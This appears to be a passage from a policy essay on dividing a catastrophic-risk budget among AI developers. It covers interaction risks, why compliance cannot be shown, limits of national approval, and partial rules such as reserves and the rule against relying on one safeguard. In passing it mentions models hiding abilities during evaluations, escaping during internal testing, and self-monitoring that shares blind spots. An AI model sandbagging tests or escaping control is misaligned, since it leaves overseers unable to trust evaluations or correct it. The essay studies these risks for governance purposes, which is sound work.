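Suppose criminals use one developer's model to find a flaw in hospital software, a second developer's model to write an attack, and a third's to run the agents that spread it. Each developer might show that its own model would have done little harm alone. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that interactions between AI systems can create risks that are hard to predict by studying each system separately.

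The law offers one way to assign such a risk. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate. They think AI companies should similarly remain responsible when others misuse their models. EUROCONTROL's limit for air traffic management likewise counted shared accidents in full. If all three developers counted the hospital attack in full, the sum of their risks would overstate the total, which is safer than understating it.

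However, liability decides who pays after the harm. Kierans and colleagues make the related point that the US cap on what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident does nothing to limit the chance of one. To stay within its share, a developer has to estimate its risk beforehand. In the hospital example, that risk depends on what competitors' models can do, so a developer could exceed its share without changing anything if a competitor released a better model.

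The authority could instead count the risk from interactions against the reserve. *CENTRY* similarly allows extra terms for interactions when it divides the risk of one AI system among its parts. Ten developers form 45 pairs. If each pair adds a risk of 10^-6 per year, the pairs together add 4.5 × 10^-5, which just fits in the hypothetical reserve. Twenty developers form 190 pairs, which would add 1.9 × 10^-4, almost twice the total budget. Doubling the number of developers therefore strains the reserve more than the individual shares. This calculation also leaves out attacks that need three models.

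No company can manage such a reserve, because none controls the others' models. The authority would have to hold it, watch for combinations, and have the power to require changes even from a developer that was within all five of its own shares.

### Showing compliance

Developers would have to rely on estimates to show that they met a share of 10^-6 per year, because observation would take too long. Ten developers would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, even if they were all alike and none changed.

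Wisakanto and colleagues have developed a method for estimating AI risks. Assessors trace the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, record the evidence and assumptions behind each step, and place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. When there is little data, broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than a precise figure. They could also be used in a risk budget, because a developer would pass if the top of its band was within its share.

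One bad estimate can outweigh all the good ones. Suppose assessors put each of the fifty listed risks at no more than 10^-6, and 49 of those judgements are right. If the other risk is really 10^-4, that risk alone uses up the entire total. Order-of-magnitude bands don't protect against an assessor who chooses a band two steps too low.

Recent attempts to quantify AI risk don't suggest that assessors can reliably avoid such errors. Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime estimate depended on a very uncertain figure for existing losses, and they set no numerical standard for biological weapons. *CENTRY* infers risk from a system's behaviour rather than observing harm directly, and somebody must still decide how bad each outcome would be. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

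AI developers have no natural experiment as long as the one available to the physicists who assessed the collider, and even that one left a wide range of bounds on the risk. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of natural collisions like those the physicists planned. From this, one team derived upper bounds on the risk of a ten-year run that ranged from 2 × 10^-11 to 10^-5, a factor of 500,000, depending on the assumptions.

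Supporters can reasonably reply that airspace planners estimate collision risk from height errors, and that an AI authority could similarly estimate risk by counting escapes from testing, thefts of models and failed safeguards. But planners have a model that converts height errors into expected collisions, and nobody has a comparable model of how often an escaped AI system would cause a million deaths.

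Unlike an altimeter, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Touzet and colleagues consider the possibility that models will routinely hide abilities during evaluations. They add that nobody can directly test some extreme outcomes, such as loss of control.

Estimates can still be useful without proving compliance. The US Navy doesn't certify submarines by probabilities, but engineers have estimated the likelihood of fires in their new lithium-ion batteries to help improve designs. An AI developer could likewise use an estimate to find its weakest safeguard. For frequent harms, such as fraud, a regulator could check the estimate against what happened the next year. For a catastrophe with a permitted probability of 10^-6, the premise with the least support is that the limit has been met.

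### Refusing approval

Aviation regulators can keep an unsafe design out of service. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI, and 86% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But a safety standard is easier to establish than a budget, because each country can apply a standard to the companies under its jurisdiction, while a budget has to cover everyone who contributes to the risk.

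Suppose that six of the ten developers are under an authority's control and stay within their shares, while the other four each accept a 1% yearly risk. The six together contribute at most 3 × 10^-5 to the yearly risk. The other four contribute about 3.9% if their risks are independent, which is nearly 400 times the total budget, so shutting down all six controlled companies would hardly reduce the combined risk.

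Supporters can answer that any rule on AI has this weakness, and that the weakness is an argument for international agreement. ICAO shows that many countries can adopt a common safety target without a world government. But when no single body has to refuse approval, traffic can continue even if the target isn't met, as it has over the North Atlantic through years of missed targets for collision risk.

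According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. If a model can escape during internal testing, an authority that reviews only public releases may act too late. It would also have to approve some training runs and internal uses, and inspectors would need information that companies now keep secret.

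Touzet and colleagues leave open whether AI needs its own equivalent of ICAO and who should audit developers' risk estimates. Governments could decide both questions. This premise is therefore easier to satisfy than the one on compliance, because governments could create an international authority by treaty but could not make a risk of 10^-6 measurable that way.

### Versions that need fewer premises

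A society that rejects the full budget can still adopt parts of it. Each of the following rules could be useful even if nobody can show that a developer meets a limit of 10^-6.

| Rule | What it needs | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Add up developers' limits and compare the sum with a total | A rough ceiling and limits in the same unit | Show that the actual risk is within the sum |
| Keep a reserve for unknown causes | Agreement on a margin | Show that the margin is large enough |
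| Forbid dependence on one safeguard | A list of the worst outcomes and someone to enforce the rule | Rule out several safeguards failing together |
| Revise shares after incidents | Honest reporting and an independent investigator | Learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives |

Adding up the limits requires the least agreement. If ten companies each published a limit of 1% a year, anyone could work out the combined risk of 9.6% a year and ask the companies to justify it. Kent and a regulator who would tolerate 10^-4 disagree by a factor of a hundred billion, but both would reject that total. The total would not show which company should reduce its risk, or by how much.

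There are currently few AI risk limits that could be added together. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement allowed them to define those thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by probability. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly treat each risk separately and include little on how to combine them. Some harms may also be hard to add together, because deaths, lost privacy and damage to public trust have no obvious common unit. A total would be most useful if companies stated limits for the same definition of catastrophe.

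A reserve can work as a safety margin even if there is no total to take it from. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to leave a margin for tests that miss a model's full abilities, for improvements after the test, and for people who get around safeguards. For example, a company that considers a model dangerous once it completes half of a set of hacking tasks could add protections when the model completes a third. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' frameworks often leave such margins out. Omitting the margin assumes that the tests are exactly right, although developers can reasonably object that any margin is partly guesswork.

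The rule against relying on one safeguard comes closest to what regulators require of aircraft. Nuclear engineers apply a similar rule. They assume that a major coolant pipe has burst and that the worst single failure has disabled part of the safety system, and they must show that the reactor would stay safe, regardless of how likely either event is. An AI developer could assume users have found a way around the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and test whether its filters and account checks would still stop them.

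This test needs no baseline or exposure unit, and it can reveal a weak design before anyone is hurt. It is less reliable for AI than for a reactor, because a capable model may search for a way past every barrier at once. The safeguards may also share a weakness. If a company uses copies of the same model to do the work and to monitor it, both may miss the same problem. Inspectors would have to look for such common causes of failure, as engineers do in aircraft.

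An authority could start with rough shares and improve them by revising limits after incidents. If a model escaped from testing, for instance, the authority could reduce that developer's share for loss of control until an investigator found the cause and the company fixed it. Regulators did much the same with thrust reversers after the Lauda Air crash. The method suits frequent, survivable incidents. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the authority would have to rely on warning signs.

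Cutting a developer's share of the risk budget after every incident it reports would also give developers a reason not to report. As with height errors in airspace, honest reporting can make an organisation look more dangerous. The authority could reduce this problem by penalising concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and by tightening the limits of all developers with the same weakness, including those that had not yet reported an incident.
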